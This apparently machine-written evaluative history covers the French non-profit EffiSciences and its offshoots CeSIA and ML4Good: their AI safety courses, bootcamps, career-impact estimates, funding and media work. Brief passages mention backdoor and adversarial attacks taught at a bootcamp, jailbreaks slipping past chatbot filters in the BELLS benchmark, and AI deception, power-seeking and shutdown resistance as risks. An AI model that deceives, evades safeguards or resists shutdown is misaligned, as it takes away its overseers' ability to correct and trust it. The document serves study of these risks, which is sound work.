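# EffiSciences and its influence on AI safety in France

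## What EffiSciences was and how it taught AI safety

EffiSciences is a French non-profit that began work in January 2022. Its stated mission is to mobilise scientific research against the most pressing problems of the century, and it chose to work on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. EffiSciences focused on field-building, which means bringing people, teaching, money and institutions into a research field, and did very little AI safety research itself. Most of its field-building took place among students at a few highly selective French universities.

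Two other organisations came out of EffiSciences' AI unit. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), founded in 2024, took on the university teaching and added policy and media work. ML4Good runs residential bootcamps in machine learning and AI safety in several countries. The three organisations share people, courses and a track record, so it is easy to credit one with another's work. Most of the figures come from the organisations themselves.

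### People and plan

By June 2023 EffiSciences had four employees and about 20 volunteers, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023). This is the fullest account of the early years, and it was written by insiders. The co-founders include Siméon Campos and Jérémy Andréoletti. According to his OECD biography, Campos later founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Andréoletti, a computational biologist from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, had helped start a group there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Florent Berthet, the executive director, had co-founded and run the movement's French association. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who also signs as Segerie, led the AI unit from 2022 to 2024 and did much of the teaching.

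AI was only part of EffiSciences' work. Andréoletti describes its report on "mission-driven" research, with recommendations for French institutions, and its seminar on the same subject. Its biological-risks unit taught a yearly seminar at ENS.

In 2022, France had an established academic field of AI ethics but, according to the organisers, almost no teaching on AI safety. Dana and colleagues wrote that most of the country's top talents had not yet learned about the most dangerous risks. CeSIA later called the course it inherited from EffiSciences the only accredited one in France on the safety of general-purpose AI, and suggested, with a question mark, that it was the first in continental Europe since 2022. In *CV Segerie 2026*, Segerie (2026) called it the first of its kind in the EU, without a question mark. These claims all come from people who taught the course or worked with those who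 did. The claim about France is plausible, since students who wanted a safety internship there could not find one. It is also narrow, because French laboratories may well have worked on related questions, such as the robustness of neural networks, without calling the work safety.

EffiSciences called its June 2023 plan ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. A student would hear about the risks, learn enough machine learning to work on them, then move into research. EffiSciences had so far worked mostly on exposure and technical training. It wanted to expand into research by taking interns and opening positions, and to leave the final steps, especially promoting concrete governance measures, to other organisations. Its intention to leave governance to others was never very firm. In the post that set out the plan, Dana and colleagues also promised more governance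 work in the coming year, and within twelve months some of them had set up CeSIA, with policy as one of its main activities.

Dana and colleagues gave several reasons for starting at elite universities. The field had so few internships and doctoral places, they argued, that only extremely motivated and talented people would get through, so organisers should "optimize for a very small number of people". They thought such people could be recognised in advance but offered no test of this, and a programme that recruits mainly at the most selective schools is badly placed to test it. Their other main reason was academic approval. AI ethics already had this approval, which made it easy for professors to teach it and find support for research. If the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety won the same approval, students would no longer have to choose between AI safety and an academic career.

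### The bootcamp

ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, was the activity the organisers rated highest. EffiSciences rented a large house, usually in the countryside, where 16 to 20 trainees and two teachers stayed for about ten days. It was free for students and cost the organisers about €900 per person.

In *ML for Good*, an early flyer in French, EffiSciences asked that applicants have strong motivation, a little coding experience, at least a year of higher education that included some mathematics, and a wish to improve the world. It told anyone unsure about their coding to apply anyway, and said it could cover travel.

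The flyer also lists the programme. Students spent the first morning on PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, and the afternoon programming ResNet, an image-recognition network, from scratch. On day two they wrote their own optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's internal numbers during training. They then attacked networks using hidden backdoors and inputs altered slightly to fool the model. On day three they built GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that was the centrepiece of the technical training. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network on which modern chatbots run. On day four they ran experiments on language models. On day five they learned reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and had the afternoon off. Day six covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, first for images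 and then for language.

The daytime programme turned to the AI safety literature only on day seven, with a discussion of rival research agendas. Students picked a project on day eight and worked on it until the end of day nine.

Most of the argument about risk took place in the evenings. After about seven hours of technical work, students got a summary of AGI Safety Fundamentals (a widely used introductory reading course), talks on the safety literature and presentations by machine-learning researchers. The flyer also advertises workshops on rationality and forecasting, and meetings with experts who might offer internships.

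So a student who came for AI safety spent most of the camp learning ordinary machine learning, though interpretability and adversarial attacks belong to both. The technical material drew on MLAB, a longer and much more expensive bootcamp in Berkeley, California, where Ségerie had been a teaching assistant. Dana and colleagues chose a shorter format because, in their experience, much of the value lay in "kickstarting" people, which meant showing them that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. Technical skill could come afterwards, through study groups and hackathons. This emphasis on motivation makes the camp hard to evaluate by what students learned there, since its success depends on what they did next.

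Later participants describe a similar intensity. The March 2024 camp in Britain had activities from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on most days, according to *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*. In *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant in that year's German camp found the content introductory but ambitious and warned that "there really is no weekend". Both participants warmly recommended the bootcamp. People who write about a free bootcamp on a forum are likely to be those who enjoyed it, so these accounts are better evidence of the camps' format than of their quality.

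### The Turing Seminar and the training days

The Turing Seminar made AI safety part of the official curriculum. It had ten two-hour sessions, with about a thousand slides by Ségerie. The sessions began with what current AI systems could do, then covered how AI might cause great harm, and ended with interpretability. Students could take it at ENS Ulm in Paris, at ENS Paris-Saclay, or in the MVA, ENS Paris-Saclay's master's programme in mathematics and machine learning, which many French AI researchers attended.

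Forty students had attended by June 2023. Dana and colleagues counted three courses at three top universities, but the MVA is a programme of ENS Paris-Saclay, so the venues they named belong to only two institutions. CeSIA also counted two in its later announcement. Ségerie was also involved in another MVA course, Responsible Machine Learning, and mentions on his website that he evaluated student groups there on technical safety projects.

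The organisers admitted that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". Many of the best students wanted an internship in France, but none of those on offer involved AI safety, so students could not pursue the interest the course had raised. The organisers kept the course because it showed that a subject such as interpretability was mature enough for a university to teach, and because it gave them credibility and contacts inside the schools. Their main advice on teaching was to break up the lecture, with ten-minute discussions among students in some sessions and exercises after each part.

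EffiSciences also offered a one-day version with less technical detail for people who would not sit through ten sessions. By June 2023 it had run the day three times, for a total of 45 students, at a cost of €100 for food, plus the preparation. The talks are on YouTube in French. Dana and colleagues thought the day was a cheap way to teach the basics and a good filter for the bootcamp, and they planned to hold it regularly.

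### Hackathons, talks and study groups

The rest of the programme was more useful for its lessons than for recruitment. In October 2022 EffiSciences and 42 AI held a hackathon on robustness under distribution shift, which means keeping a model reliable when its inputs differ from its training data. About 150 students came, and the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks. A two-month remote hackathon on the same topic followed at the Collège de France and counted as an assignment in an AI course. The organisers spent about €12,000 and concluded that they had used too much time and money for the results. They would have preferred a "thinkathon", where participants spent their time thinking about the risks instead of working in PyTorch. However, they thought the scale of the events had made EffiSciences known to French institutions.

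EffiSciences also hosted four hackathons with Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety. These were cheaper to run because Apart Research supplied the format and paid for the food, and EffiSciences only had to book a university room. EffiSciences teams won three prizes, though none of their proposals had led to a finished publication by June 2023. The organisers recommended these events for students who already knew the subject and wanted to try research for two days.

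Talks reached the most people but had the least effect. About 250 students heard an introduction to AI risk, and EffiSciences was still in touch with around ten of them. Dana and colleagues blamed the lack of quick feedback between speaker and audience, and concluded that drawing a student in takes one-to-one contact. There were also talks for established researchers, with guests such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the organisers say these led to some collaborations.

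The clearest failure was the Lovelace programme, which tried to keep students working on AI safety after the bootcamp. In November 2022 EffiSciences formed four groups of five, most of them ML4Good alumni, to work on safety projects. It expected members to hold each other to account and so need little mentoring. Remote groups had trouble finding a time to meet and soon stopped meeting. Some participants lost time and motivation once they were on their own, and gave up. The groups could ask for help but did not. For future attempts, the organisers recommended a minimum weekly curriculum, regular meetings, and mentoring at least every three weeks.

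EffiSciences succeeded with a simpler format. In the spring of 2023 it began meeting every Friday at ENS Ulm for a talk, a discussion and some hours of working side by side. A couple of people came at first, then about 15 each week.

Several of these disappointments arose because EffiSciences could interest and train students but had few places to send them. Dana and colleagues found it "quite difficult" to get people to take the final step into research. They tried to create openings in France through internships at EffiSciences and perhaps a research laboratory in Paris. They had one research intern at the time, and the research part of ExTRA was still mostly a plan in June 2023.

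### CeSIA, ML4Good and what stayed behind

The AI unit became a separate organisation, CeSIA, in the first half of 2024. CeSIA gave March 2024 as its creation date in its public announcement, but described itself on its fundraising page as "established in May 2024 by EffiSciences". The two dates may not conflict, since a team can start work some weeks before it presents itself to donors. The legal separation took longer. Berthet told a prospective donor that the money should go to EffiSciences, which was CeSIA's legal structure until CeSIA could register as its own non-profit.

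Much of the team carried over to CeSIA. Ségerie became its executive director, and Berthet ran its operations while still executive director of EffiSciences. Manuel Bimich, who had been with the AI unit since its early days, took charge of strategy. Alexandre Variengien, the head of research, had experience from Redwood Research, an American safety laboratory. The scientific director, Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University, was a regular visitor to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. When a commenter asked whether such a small group could do advocacy, research and field-building at once, Berthet answered that field-building was the part they were sure of, because they had done it for two years at EffiSciences.

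ML4Good separated more gradually, because it had started to spread almost immediately. Alumni of the first French camp formed a group in Lausanne and ran their own camp in February 2023 with help from EffiSciences, and another team was preparing one in Germany. CeSIA announced a dedicated organisation, with Nia Gardner as executive director, to increase the number of camps to ten a year. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025 to ML4Good under its own name, after earlier support in May 2024.

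In an interview with Gergő Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, said that the camps now recruited working professionals as well as students and cost about €30,000 each on average. For 20 participants, that is €1,500 per person, compared with €900 in 2023. Oliveira guessed that camps had cost more before the organisation became full-time. The 2023 figure does not support this, but Dana and colleagues gave no breakdown and may have left out unpaid teaching time. A first governance camp followed in July 2025, with Ségerie among the instructors. ML4Good (2026) advertised four eight-day camps in France and Britain for the second half of 2026, two technical and two on governance and strategy, still free apart from travel.

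EffiSciences itself continued to work on biology. In March 2025 it held a five-day biosecurity bootcamp on the ML4Good model, which had 14 participants from eight countries and cost €6,000 in total. According to the final report, 11 participants completed a small project, but an October 2025 addendum, which took precedence where the two disagreed, reduced that number to nine. Both counts are self-reported. EffiSciences then planned three regional editions for 2026 and 2027. No record has been found of these taking place, or of any other EffiSciences activity in 2026.

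EffiSciences' successors describe its history in ways that blur who did what. CeSIA wrote in its announcement, "We began our work by creating the ML4Good bootcamps", but the bootcamps were created two years before CeSIA existed. In his 2026 CV, Ségerie credits career changes to "CeSIA and ML4Good" and lists EffiSciences as a previous employer. ML4Good, however, told applicants to the July 2025 camp that it had started as an EffiSciences project.

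The fairest way to divide the credit is by date. Everything the AI unit organised up to early 2024 counts as EffiSciences' direct work. Work the same people have done since then as CeSIA or ML4Good counts as inherited. EffiSciences brought them together, paid for the first courses and lent its legal structure, but other organisations made the later decisions and raised most of the later money. The Turing Seminar therefore moves from direct to inherited work in 2024, although the teacher and much of the material stayed the same. SaferAI counts as neither, because it was a co-founder's own venture after leaving EffiSciences. Even the direct work may have changed little if the students would have found AI safety anyway, which became more likely after ChatGPT put AI in the news at the end of 2022.

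## What became of the people it trained, and how outsiders judged the record

The most detailed results for EffiSciences' AI work date from June 2023. Dana and colleagues reported that its AI unit had reached 700 students in about a year and that 30 of them were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. They also counted 43 "highly engaged" people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents.

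The 43 people counted as highly engaged had to be convinced of the problem and working on it in some way. That could mean an internship or a policy job, but also studying, writing blog posts or helping to run a course. The count also seems to include the organisers, since Dana and colleagues' table of results has a separate row for the founding of the AI unit, for "founders & volunteers". The bootcamps produced 16 of the 43 and the hackathons three, which leaves 24 from everything else. EffiSciences had about that many staff and volunteers at the time. The match may be a coincidence, because some of them worked on other causes and some had probably come through the bootcamps. Still, a fair share of the 43 may be people who ran the programme.

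### The counterfactual measure

To compare their activities, Dana and colleagues estimated a single number for each, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent". This is the amount of full-time AI safety work people will do in the coming months because of the activity. A graduate who then spends half the week on AI safety, but would otherwise have spent none, counts as 0.5. Someone who would have worked on it full-time anyway counts as zero.

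The two French bootcamps scored 7.4 equivalents in total, or 3.7 per camp. That is about 0.2 for each of the 36 participants, or a little under 0.5 for each of the 16 who became highly involved. At €900 per participant, the camps cost about €32,400, or roughly €4,400 per equivalent, excluding staff time.

Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that pay for teachers, assistants and a cook was the largest cost of the later ML4Good camps. These camps cost €30,000 each on average, so each equivalent would cost about €8,100 if they did as well as the first two. British camps cost more. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave £82,300 for two of them.

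Dana and colleagues also gave a rough outcome for most of the other activities:

| Activity | Students | Outcome by June 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Turing Seminar | 40 | 5 looking to learn more | 13% |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |

The bootcamps look more than 20 times as effective as the hackathons per student, but only about twice as effective per euro. The hackathons cost about €12,000 in all, or €4,000 for each highly involved person, compared with about €2,000 for the bootcamps. Part of the bootcamps' advantage comes from selection, because they chose participants for motivation. Dana and colleagues did not explain how they divided the credit for students who had attended a talk or a training day before a bootcamp.

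### Why the estimate is probably too high

The organisers made these estimates themselves, in a post that also asked for donations, and did not publish their reasoning for any individual case. They wrote that 3.7 "new full-time persons started working on AI safety" after each camp. That claim is stronger than their definition allows, because the 7.4 equivalents are a forecast spread over people, many of whom were still studying.

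A forecast for the coming months is also a weak predictor of careers. The Lovelace study groups fell apart even though most of their members were bootcamp graduates, and internships were scarce. A student who was highly engaged in June 2023 could therefore have left the field within a year without changing the figures.

A later follow-up of another programme suggests that far more graduates may work in AI safety than entered the field because of their training. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* tracked graduates of an introductory AI safety course, using a 2024 survey and the career plans they had stated in 2022. It found 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start of the course. BlueDot judged that only 20 of the 123 would not have been in the field without the course, and claimed to have sped up or improved the work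 of another 85.

BlueDot took full credit for about 16% of the graduates working in the field, and for about 6% of everyone who took the course. EffiSciences' figures imply equivalent shares of 46% of highly involved bootcamp graduates and 20% of all participants. If BlueDot's 16% applied to the 16 highly involved graduates, the two French camps would have added two or three people to the field instead of 7.4.

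That comparison may be too harsh on EffiSciences. A residential camp is more intense than a course, and French students in 2022 had fewer other ways into AI safety, so more of them may have depended on the camp. BlueDot also evaluated its own course. The true figure for the French camps could be anywhere between these estimates, and 7.4 is best read as the optimistic end. Even at two or three people, the direct cost would be about €12,500 each, which is cheap if they stay in the field for several years.

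Other programmes have also struggled to measure their effect on the people they train. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a research training programme asked its alumni whether it had improved their publications and what else it had led to. One in five respondents reported another outcome, such as starting a research organisation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, lists retention after one, two or three years as an open question. It calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and acknowledges having no method for measuring it yet. EffiSciences did try to measure it in 2023, but a later check on the same 43 people is missing.

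The AI safety field was small enough for a few dozen people to matter. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, although one commenter thought the method missed dozens of organisations. EffiSciences' 23 people would be almost 6% of that total, but they include students and volunteers, while the 400 covers only people working at organisations, so its real share was certainly lower.

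### The careers that can be traced

Dana and colleagues did not name the 43, and most of the careers that can be followed by name belong to founders and staff.

Siméon Campos of SaferAI is the most prominent person to come out of EffiSciences, but he helped to found it and was not one of its students. His career is therefore better evidence of the kind of people who started EffiSciences than of what its teaching did. Judged by its funding, SaferAI is a serious organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $214,000 for SaferAI in the second half of 2022, EffiSciences' first year. It recommended another $95,000 in 2024 and $200,000 in 2025, plus up to $111,000 in matching funds.

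Much the same is true of CeSIA's first team. Its head of research, Alexandre Variengien, was also a co-founder (OECD, *Alexandre Variengien*). Besides his time at Redwood Research, he had already written his master's thesis at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and been second author of a well-known interpretability paper, according to CeSIA. Vincent Corruble and Florent Berthet had also started out elsewhere. EffiSciences gave these people somewhere in Paris to work on AI safety, which is a real contribution, but it did not train them.

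Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is harder to classify. His CV lists a research internship in neuroimaging and a year as technical head of a start-up before he took over EffiSciences' AI unit in 2022. So EffiSciences gave him his first long job in AI safety, and he has stayed in the field since. But he had already taught at its first camps, so he belongs with the staff whose time EffiSciences made available rather than with the people it trained.

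The best-documented result among bootcamp participants is the Lausanne group, which was already planning its second camp when Dana and colleagues wrote in June 2023. This is strong evidence that the first French camp moved some participants to act, though in Switzerland rather than France. The group also provided training, so its existence does not show how many participants went on to do research or policy work.

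Segerie gives a more impressive list in 2026, writing that alumni of CeSIA and ML4Good now work at the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, and at LawZero, the safety laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio, as well as at the French company Mistral, MATS Research, the GPAI Policy Lab and Seldon Lab. He names no alumni and gives no roles or dates, so outsiders cannot check the list against the employers' own pages or tell whether any of these people attended an EffiSciences activity before 2024. A job at Mistral, which builds language models, may not involve safety work.

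The list is plausible, because a programme with several hundred alumni would probably have placed someone at each of these employers. But the claim comes from the person who designed the curriculum, and it is not yet a record of what EffiSciences' French students did.

### From "more than 30" careers to "hundreds"

In 2024 CeSIA told potential donors that its team had reached more than 1,000 students and guided "more than 30 people" towards AI safety careers. The number of students had grown by at least 300 since June 2023, but the number of people guided towards careers had barely changed. The simplest explanation is that nobody had updated the careers count, since CeSIA referred readers to the 2023 post for details.

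By 2026 the number was much larger. Segerie wrote that "hundreds of professionals" had moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, and that others had replicated the bootcamp more than 20 times. At about 20 people per camp, that makes somewhat over 400 participants, so close to half of them would have had to change careers for the total to reach 200.

EffiSciences called about the same share of its first 36 participants "highly involved" in 2023, and its definition of involvement included people who were still studying. The claim of "hundreds" is therefore accurate only if "transitioned" is defined as loosely, or if CeSIA's courses and events account for many more people. At the 2023 estimate of 0.2 full-time equivalents per participant, 400 people would yield about 80 full-time equivalents, which would still be a large result for a cheap programme but fewer than the hundreds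 of careers claimed.

Most of the increase must have come after EffiSciences handed the camps over, because its first two camps account for only 36 people. ML4Good grew quickly, and Oliveira told Gaspar that there would be 12 camps in 2025. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, CeSIA's late 2025 appeal for funds, gives the number of people trained as 200 a year. The website for CeSIA's textbook gives it as 250 a year.

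Much of this growth took place abroad, in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Latin America, though there is no published breakdown of careers by country. After a Brazilian camp in July 2024, CeSIA reported that participants had created or revived four AI safety groups in the region. A camp's location is also a poor guide to where its effects occur. An Indian professional living in Germany found the Lyon camp on an international job board and wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* about it. By June 2023, EffiSciences had decided to teach in English and recruit from other countries.

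The spread of the camps is probably EffiSciences' largest effect on AI safety as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the group's effect in France. The only career figure that comes mainly from French activities is still the original 30.

ML4Good's selection process raises another doubt about the later numbers. Oliveira said each round drew 130 to 150 applications, and the team interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20. The interviewers cared most about applicants' motivation and plans, and some applicants already knew the field. This is a sensible way to find people who will go into AI safety, but the better it works, the more of them would have done so without the camp.

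### What outsiders made of it

In a public comment on CeSIA's 2024 appeal, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether doing advocacy, research and field-building together would spread the organization too thin.

Berthet called this a "great point" and said CeSIA might have to narrow its work. He argued that the three activities supported each other. Teaching brought in volunteers, and CeSIA had more than 15. Technical work helped it gain access to public institutions, and the research was one project that needed few people. He acknowledged that advocacy had hardly started. The equivalent of about half a staff member and three or four volunteers worked on public awareness, and CeSIA had not yet begun policy advocacy as such.

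CeSIA later narrowed its work, though perhaps not in the way this reply suggested. Berthet had been most confident about field-building, but by 2026 Segerie described a team of seven working on French, European and international policy, while ML4Good ran the bootcamps separately. Segerie still taught the Turing Seminar, but student training was no longer one of CeSIA's three main tracks.

The closest thing to a published review is Zvi Mowshowitz's entry on "CeSIA within EffiSciences" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). Mowshowitz, a writer who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, gave it a confidence level of "Low". But he calls low confidence "still high praise", says most organisations would not make the list, and explains that the rating often reflects his own lack of time.

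Mowshowitz's entry, however, contains little evaluation. It has three sentences on what CeSIA does and nothing on what happened to its students. He credits CeSIA with the only university AI safety course in Europe, which goes further than CeSIA's own claim about France. He also says that he gave talent development low priority in 2025 and that he omits, without comment, organisations he considers poor choices, so the guide would not have included a bad review of CeSIA.

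Funders have been more generous to the successors than to EffiSciences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $48,000 for CeSIA in 2024, with EffiSciences as the receiving charity. It lists nothing for CeSIA in 2025, so it may have rejected an application, or CeSIA may not have applied. In 2026 it recommended $145,000, plus $53,000 if CeSIA raised money elsewhere. These sums are modest for the fund, which recommended $639,000 for MATS in 2024.

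CeSIA says its funders also include Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, but it does not say how much either gave. In December 2025 CeSIA announced that Longview had recommended it for $2 million over two years, which would be about three times its 2024 budget each year. CeSIA added that this was "only a recommendation" and that it had received no money yet. At the same time, its public appeal for at least $150,000 had raised nothing with nine days to go.

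ML4Good has the strongest funding record. Besides the grant for the British camps and Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant, Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists one of about $955,000 over two years. The three grants total $1.2 million. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, also funded bootcamps, though CeSIA says only that it paid for "some" of them. That money is notable because it came from a public body outside the small circle of AI safety donors.

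A grant shows that a funder thought the proposed work was worth paying for. The funder may have looked closely at past results, or relied on little more than a good application and a team it knew. Repeated and growing grants, such as Open Philanthropy's to ML4Good, are better evidence because the funder has had a chance to see what happened to its money. But Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe only what the money is for, and give no figures for how many graduates found work or would have found it anyway. The larger grants also went to ML4Good years after EffiSciences' first camps, and Longview made its recommendation when CeSIA was mainly doing international policy, so neither is much evidence about the student programme of 2022 and 2023.

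No independent evaluation of EffiSciences or ML4Good has turned up. The published evidence from participants is mostly about satisfaction. Segerie reports that 98% would recommend the bootcamp, and one person who attended the 2025 French camp wrote in a comment on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* that they left with a "specific step-by-step plan". ML4Good rejects about 20 people per camp after interviewing them, and many must be nearly as motivated as those it accepts. An outside researcher could fairly easily run a better test by asking both groups what they are doing two years after the camp.

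## Bringing AI risk into French public debate

Dana and colleagues wrote that, as of June 2023, EffiSciences had appeared in several French media outlets to explain its overall approach but had not yet had the chance to discuss AI risks in particular. They wanted to change this. French outlets had started to run articles and opinion pieces on AI regularly, and the team believed that teaching AI safety to university students qualified it to comment.

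The material EffiSciences had published by then suited people who were already curious. Its YouTube recordings of the training days, and later of the Turing Seminar, gave French speakers a free introduction to a subject whose literature is mostly in English. But recordings of a university course were unlikely to reach a mass audience, and the team reported no viewing figures.

### Why advocacy became a core activity

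In its 2024 appeal to donors, CeSIA wrote that public advocacy had not been a priority before but would now be one of its core activities. In its public announcement, CeSIA explained that it expected any technical solution to stall if policymakers and the public did not understand the problem. It also reasoned that policymakers listen to their families, colleagues and communities, so a better-informed public should eventually lead to better policy.

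France looked like a good place to try this. It was about to host the AI Action Summit, it had expressed strong reservations about the EU's AI Act, and it favoured open-source AI, which CeSIA feared would make misuse harder to control. CeSIA warned donors that if the project failed, France might adopt positions that undermined international coordination.

The means were modest. The 12-month budget of $338,000 included a part-time media expert and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops.

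For a general audience, CeSIA also preferred demonstrated failures to abstract ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Some examples came from its own benchmark, BELLS, which tests filters meant to catch attempts to misuse a chatbot. Every filter tested caught less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) in at least one set.

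### The op-ed and the press

CeSIA's best-known early article was a 2024 op-ed titled, in its English version, "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". CeSIA told donors that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported the op-ed and that it had appeared in "a major French newspaper", but did not name the newspaper or list the signatories. Red lines are uses or capabilities of AI that governments would agree to prohibit. They have a practical advantage because governments can agree to ban something without agreeing on how likely it is. The idea later became the basis of CeSIA's international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

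Bengio's support gave CeSIA, then a new organisation, credibility it could not have earned so quickly by itself. However, he was addressing French readers before CeSIA existed. In November 2023 he was one of 14 specialists who wrote in Le Monde about the negotiations over the AI Act. Their article, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), argued that giving up strong rules for generative AI would weaken Europe's historic position. French newspapers would therefore have carried some warnings from Bengio without CeSIA, but CeSIA contributed the specific demand for red lines.

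The later appearances are harder to assess. Segerie lists TF1, France's main television channel, and France Inter, its main public radio station, and says that Le Monde and Les Échos featured or cited CeSIA, but he gives no dates or programme titles. Next to TF1 he adds "Innovation Days", which may refer to an event rather than a broadcast. The list shows that journalists came to treat CeSIA as a source on AI risk, but it does not show how many people heard the message. Much of the press coverage came from the red lines campaign in 2025.

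### The video with three million views

CeSIA almost certainly reached its largest audience through YouTube. The team says it collaborated with, advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and that one video passed three million views in a month. Segerie later mentioned a video with four million views, presumably the same one.

Neither account names the video or its maker, and Segerie says only that it was about AI risks. The team's role is also unclear. CeSIA describes the video as a result of its advice, while Segerie writes that he "collaborated" on it, which could mean anything from answering questions to helping with the script. The YouTuber probably deserves most of the credit for the audience.

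CeSIA claimed that the video had reached "almost 10%" of French people who use YouTube. It assumed that half the population, or about 34 million people, uses the site, so three million views would be 9%. That counts every view as a different person in France, but some people watch a video twice, and a French-language video also draws viewers in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and Africa. If a quarter of the views came from abroad and each viewer in France watched 1.2 times on average, the audience would be 1.9 million, or between 5% and 6%. The share would be lower still if more than half of the French use YouTube. So 10% is close to the maximum for the first month, although even a few per cent of a country's YouTube users is a remarkable audience for this subject.

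CeSIA also suggested that this might be a larger share than any AI safety video had reached in another language. That may still be true. In 2026, the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that its English-language video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, had passed ten million views. By CeSIA's method, that would be about 6% of YouTube users in the United States, and a smaller share of all English speakers.

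CeSIA was early in using this channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described social video as a change of strategy for AI safety groups, whose donors had spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions. The campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million. At least several months earlier, CeSIA had learned how valuable an established creator's audience was.

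Credit for this success belongs more to CeSIA than to EffiSciences. CeSIA wrote in its announcement that, apart from the training, it had done most of the listed work in the previous six months.

### The dispute over catastrophic risk

In *AI* (2024), a national strategy published that March, the French government's Artificial Intelligence Commission asked whether people should be afraid of AI and answered "No", while calling for vigilance. It compared AI to trains and electricity, which had also aroused both imaginary and justified fears. The commission wrote that existential threats were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not be "the alpha and omega" of France's approach. It described the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote mistakenly cites the open letter calling for a pause.

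EffiSciences had set out its view a year earlier in *An overview of AI risks* (2023). The two documents differ in tone but describe similar risks. EffiSciences divided the risks into malicious use, accidents and loss of control, and systemic problems, while the commission's categories were malicious use, imperfection and systemic risk. Both covered bias, privacy, cyberattacks and jobs.

The commission and EffiSciences disagreed mainly about how much to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. The commission based its reassurance on "today's AI", and what it wrote about the systems of 2024 was compatible with EffiSciences's position. EffiSciences marked deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down as future risks, and argued that researchers should deal with the underlying weaknesses before AI automated much of the economy.

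EffiSciences and the commission also disagreed about whether AI was already making biological weapons easier to produce. EffiSciences cited a 2023 paper in which language models helped untrained users plan how to make a pandemic pathogen. The commission cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and concluded that generative AI did not seem to make such weapons easier to produce than an online search did. The commission had the better evidence for the models of the time, because a chatbot's help matters only if it goes beyond what people could already find. But both studies covered old models and provide little evidence about those of 2026.

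The commission did not dismiss the extreme risks altogether. It wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new dangers, and it proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards. CeSIA could support much of this.

Fourteen experts and five organisations backed a counter-report responding to the commission. Neither CeSIA's announcement, which lists much smaller achievements, including a blog post, nor Segerie's CV mentions it. Unless other evidence appears, neither EffiSciences nor CeSIA should get credit for the counter-report.

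Other French sceptics thought that talk of catastrophe distracted people from present harms. In *Intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed in La Croix in May 2024, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne complained that the debate dwelt on machines taking over when errors and discrimination were more pressing. They were a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist, not defenders of the industry, and they criticised society for investing heavily in AI without asking about the risks. Ifri (2024), the French institute of international relations, listed diverting regulators towards long-term risks as one of the strategies used in the AI debate. In late 2024 Parliament's science office wrote, in a summary published by the Sénat, that AI was feeding irrational anxieties as much as excessive expectations.

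Some in the industry made the same complaint. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said in February 2026 that warnings from his American rivals were mostly a distraction, and that the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. Mensch competes with those companies and has an interest in lighter rules, but he could still be right about political influence.

EffiSciences replied that AI ethics, alignment and governance "must work hand in hand". Ethics would address which values to build into AI systems, alignment how to control them, and governance how society could adopt the solutions. This answers the charge that safety advocates ignore present harms, since the overview covers many of them, but it does less to answer the worry about attention. A popular video has less room than the overview for both subjects, and even in the overview, the quotations that introduce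 and close the list of risks are mostly about machines surpassing or destroying humanity, and none is about discrimination.

People worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control may find common ground more easily on policy. Independent audits and legal liability for AI companies would help with both problems, so the two camps can support the same measures for different reasons. The 2023 Le Monde op-ed is an example, as its signatories included Raja Chatila, a roboticist known for his work on AI ethics.

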